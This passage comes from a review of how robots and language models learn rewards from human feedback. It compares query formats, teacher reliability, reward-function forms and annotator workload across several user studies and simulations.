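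A stronger version of DemPref already existed. In their 2021 paper, Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain and proved that, under their model of the teacher, collecting demonstrations before preferences provides at least as much information as the reverse order. Testing INQUIRE against that version would have shown more clearly what it gains from choosing the query type. The preference-only learner is a better comparison than the older DemPref in this respect, because it also used information gain. INQUIRE did better than that learner on average, which suggests that having other query types available helps, even if the robot uses them only once or twice.

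### A teacher who never slips

The simulated teacher always chose the better of two trajectories. For a demonstration, it gave the best trajectory from a random sample, and it gave a thumbs-up to any trajectory that scored in roughly the top quarter. When correcting the robot, it looked for a large improvement from a small change. The simulation did not include fatigue or accidental button presses.

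Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be worse, and that the mistakes would differ between formats. A poor demonstration may still complete the task, but a teacher who gives a thumbs-down by mistake tells the robot the opposite of what they meant. They suggest that future work give each interaction type its own β.

This could change which query the robot should ask. Suppose two placements have rewards that differ by 0.1, and two equally likely hypotheses disagree about which is better. A preference query would provide an expected 0.47 bits of information if β is 20, but only 0.007 bits if β is 2. A robot that assumes a β of 20 for a teacher whose β is 2 would overestimate that information more than sixtyfold, and might pass over a format in which the same person is reliable.

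*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) supports the suggestion with simulations and a user study. Overestimating β badly damaged learning, and fitting it to data for each type of feedback improved learning even when people's mistakes were systematic. When teachers were very unreliable, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even with the same β for both.

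Opening with a demonstration is also risky because real people may forget about part of the task. Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot may infer the wrong weight for that distance and waste its first preference queries correcting the error. In simulations, they had the robot discard what the demonstrations implied about neglected features and assume that irrelevant features had little effect. After five preference queries, it performed 13.0% better on average than one using the standard information-gain method.

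INQUIRE also can't choose the situation in which it asks. Anand and Saisubramanian's method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects both the states to ask about and the format of the feedback. It considers how much effort each format takes and how likely the person is to respond to it. But an expert has to supply those numbers, or the robot has to learn them from the person beforehand. They also tested the method in simulation and assumed that all feedback is accurate.

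## What happened when people did the teaching

In the second half of the 2023 thesis, Callaghan had people teach a learner that chose its queries much as INQUIRE does. Callaghan wanted to know how the form of the reward function affects how well a robot learns and which queries it chooses. Admoni co-supervised the thesis, and Simmons sat on its committee.

### Weights alone, or weights and targets

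The usual reward function is a weighted sum of features, so it can represent a preference for more or less of something, but not for a moderate amount. Suppose a teacher wants toppings to cover half of a pizza. A fully covered pizza scores highest on coverage if the weight is positive, and a bare one does if the weight is negative.

Callaghan compared this weights-only form with one that also has a target value for each feature:

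R = w₁ × exp(−|target₁ − feature₁|) + w₂ × exp(−|target₂ − feature₂|) + …

Each term is largest when its feature matches the target. If the target for coverage is 0.5, the term equals the full weight for a half-covered pizza, because exp(0) = 1. For a pizza with coverage of 0.1 or 0.9, it equals exp(−0.4), or 67%, of the weight. The drawback is that the learner has to work out the targets as well as the weights.

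A third form scored each feature by its closeness to a low, a middle and a high value. Callaghan left it out of the study with people because it had done poorly in the pizza simulations.

### Demonstrations did best in simulation

In those simulations, the learner had to arrange toppings on an empty pizza to suit a simulated teacher. The hardest version had six features, including coverage and the spacing between toppings. The learner made 20 queries per session, either all of one type or chosen by the learner for their information gain. The table shows the average final reward over ten sessions. A score near 1 means the learner's pizza closely matched the teacher's ideal.

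| Teacher's reward function | Learner's reward function | Demonstrations | Preferences | Corrections | Binary ratings | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Weights only | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.432 | 0.186 | 0.999 |
| Weights only | Weights and targets | 0.997 | 0.613 | 0.271 | 0.387 | 0.960 |
| Weights and targets | Weights only | 0.961 | 0.756 | 0.487 | 0.376 | 0.952 |
| Weights and targets | Weights and targets | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.720 | 0.591 | 0.926 |

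Learners usually did better when their reward function had the same form as the teacher's. But letting the learner choose its queries never beat asking only for demonstrations. Callaghan warns against concluding that robots should ask for nothing else, because designers also have to consider the teacher's effort and frustration, which the learner in these simulations didn't account for.

The scoring also favoured demonstrations. It measured how closely the learner's pizza resembled the teacher's ideal one, and a demonstration showed the learner a pizza that the teacher had optimized for the same resemblance. A person's demonstration would be less precise.

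The low scores for binary ratings may partly reflect how the learner interpreted them. Its formula for the probability of a thumbs-up was

exp(β × reward) / (exp(β × reward) + exp(−β × reward))

which makes zero the dividing line between good and bad. The simulated teacher instead drew the line halfway between the best and worst rewards it expected, and moved it as the learner's attempts got better or worse. If the teacher gave a thumbs-down to a mediocre pizza whose reward was above zero, the learner would treat that answer as an unlikely mistake.

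### Eleven people teach two learners

Callaghan then recruited 11 people to teach both main types of learner in person, in a pizza task and a lunar lander task. Each session had 10 queries, which the learner chose from all four formats. In the lander task, the learner used 2,200 stored trajectories because generating new landings would have taken minutes per query.

Before each session, participants demonstrated the behaviour they wanted, and Callaghan measured how similar the learner's attempts were to it. In the pizza task, Callaghan gave each participant an arrangement to teach and made sure the features could describe it. This made success easier to judge, but the study didn't test what happens when people are unsure what they want, or want something the features can't express.

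Both learners made progress on the pizza task. In the lander task, the learner with targets did better. The weights-only learner improved quickly but then got worse as teaching went on. It had mostly asked for corrections at first and then switched to preferences. (Callaghan measured similarity for both learners using the features of the one with targets, which may have helped that learner.)

Callaghan offers two tentative explanations. One is that participants' answers to the preference queries were hard to learn from, since the learner with targets also tended to stop improving once it switched to preferences. The other is that the cache, a small stock of trajectories, may have limited learning. Both learners did much worse than in the original simulations, and their performance fell similarly when Callaghan reran the simulations with the cache. The simulated teacher makes no mistakes,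 so a small cache can apparently harm learning even when every answer is right.

The two explanations could both be true. If the cache produced pairs of similar landings, people's choices between them would have been close to random, but the learner would have treated those choices as reliable because it used a β of 20 for every format. The study had no comparison group in which the learner kept asking for corrections, so it can't show whether the switch to preferences caused the decline.

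The cache also changed which queries people had to answer. In the original lander simulations, learners almost always asked for demonstrations. With the cache, they asked for a mixture of query types, both in simulation and with people.

After each session, participants watched the learner's successive attempts and rated whether it appeared to have learned the goal. They thought the two learners had done about equally well, despite the measured difference in the lander task. In the pizza task, 8 of the 11 participants at least somewhat agreed that the weights-only learner had learned the goal, and 6 at least somewhat agreed that the learner with targets had.

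Such impressions can be wrong. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robot teaching and found that people infer learning from a robot's visible behaviour. Some of the robots did not learn, yet their teachers exaggerated movements and adjusted their timing to help them.

Callaghan reports how well the learners did and how well participants thought they did, but not how much effort the teaching took. The study therefore does not show whether ten queries chosen by the learner are easier to answer than ten requests for a demonstration.

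### Choosing between motions or moving the arm

In their October 2026 comparison, Merker and colleagues measured effort and found preference queries much less physically demanding than demonstrations on a physical robot. When physical demand was left out, average workload was 20.1 for preference queries and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee upright and close to the table, while keeping it away from a laptop and a person. The preference group watched simulated motions and made 20 choices before filling in the workload questionnaire. The demonstration group came from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). After three practice runs, people in this group guided a real arm through the task six times, at about 17 seconds each. The workload scores therefore reflect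 whole sessions of different kinds, not the effort of answering one query.

In the 2021 lander task, demonstrations had seemed easier than preferences, perhaps because they took only a few key presses. The preference queries also differed: participants in 2021 compared ready-made videos without guidance, while Merker and colleagues' robot chose pairs for their information gain and told people which feature to concentrate on, such as the distance to the laptop. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because neither experiment compared preferences with demonstrations under both sets of conditions.

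Everyone in the preference group answered queries both with and without the guidance. With it, they reported significantly lower workload, and the robot learned more. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, similar guidance before demonstrations did not significantly reduce workload. The researchers suggest this was because people still had to move the arm through the same task the same number of times.

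Comparing two motions isn't necessarily the easiest option for a teacher either. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, had people watch a single motion and say how to improve it, for example by moving farther from the stove. In their user studies, participants rated this method 23.9% better on average than preference comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. But the researchers first had to train the system on pairs of motions with descriptions of how they differed, and the time savings for users don't include the work of collecting those descriptions.

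### Corrections depend on how good the robot is

The 2021 experiment did not test corrections, but a 2025 study with 60 people did. Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Tesca Fitzgerald, who led the work on INQUIRE, reported it in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each participant supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time.

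The researchers programmed a competent robot to succeed in 75% of its attempts and an incompetent one to succeed in 25%. They also varied whether the arm took an efficient path, exaggerated its movement so that people could tell early where it was heading, or set off towards the wrong place. Ten people worked with each of the six combinations. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script.

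| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They now suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue does not seem to explain the difference, even though the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one 16, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. The way the arm moved had no significant effect on these error rates.

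Missed corrections are a problem for learning methods that treat silence as approval. The rates in the table imply that a typical participant left about 21 of the incompetent robot's attempts uncorrected, including about 5 failures. With the competent robot, fewer than 1 in about 44 uncorrected attempts was a failure.

Wang and colleagues instead advise treating silence more cautiously when the robot is competent. They report that failures made up 7.1% of uncorrected attempts for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one. Those figures don't match the rates in the table, which imply about 1% and 26%.

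The experiment also tested the assumption, common in algorithms that learn from corrections, that people trade precision against physical effort. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, but the relationship was weak.

These results complicate the suggestion that each interaction type should have its own β. The reliability of corrections depended on the robot, and people erred systematically, correcting the incompetent robot too little and the competent one too much. Each robot's competence stayed fixed in this experiment, but if a robot improved during a session, its teacher might shift from correcting too little to correcting too much.

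In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) treat a correction as a preference for the person's motion over the robot's, as INQUIRE does. They also assume that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in, so earlier moments were better than later ones. They tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the correction with the robot's plan was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and comparing earlier and later moments helped predict when someone would intervene.

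### Feedback on answers from language models

Developers often train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. These preference queries belong to Sorting, and people do not answer them very consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the usual model of an imperfect teacher, in which choices between close options are less reliable.

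The interface can also affect reliability. In *DxHF* (2025), 160 crowdworkers judged which of two answers was more helpful. Their judgments matched existing human labels 61.6% of the time with an ordinary display, and 66.3% with one that broke the answers into short claims and linked the related ones. Each comparison took about 18 seconds longer with the second display.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators compare pairs of long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When the annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, it took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. They agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark, although nobody had asked them to mark every good or bad passage.

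In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators work on 21 prompts with three tools. With their own tool, the annotator corrects the first wrong word and the model rewrites everything after it.

| Method | Median time per prompt | Workload (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 336 seconds | 5.4 |
| Editing an answer by hand | 681 seconds | 6.8 |
| Correcting the first wrong word | 330 seconds | 3.1 |

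One annotator found ranking tiring because it meant keeping a very long text in mind. However, each method used different software, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the interface.

These studies support the finding from robotics that the format and presentation of a query affect how hard it is to answer. They don't support applying the 2021 ranking of formats to text. Evaluating was the most burdensome archetype in 2021, but marking passages added little time for annotators who had to read both answers closely anyway. The annotators could also mark as many passages as they liked, while the 2021 lander participants had to pick a single best stretch. None of the four studies compared these formats with writing an answer from scratch, which is the closest equivalent of a demonstration.
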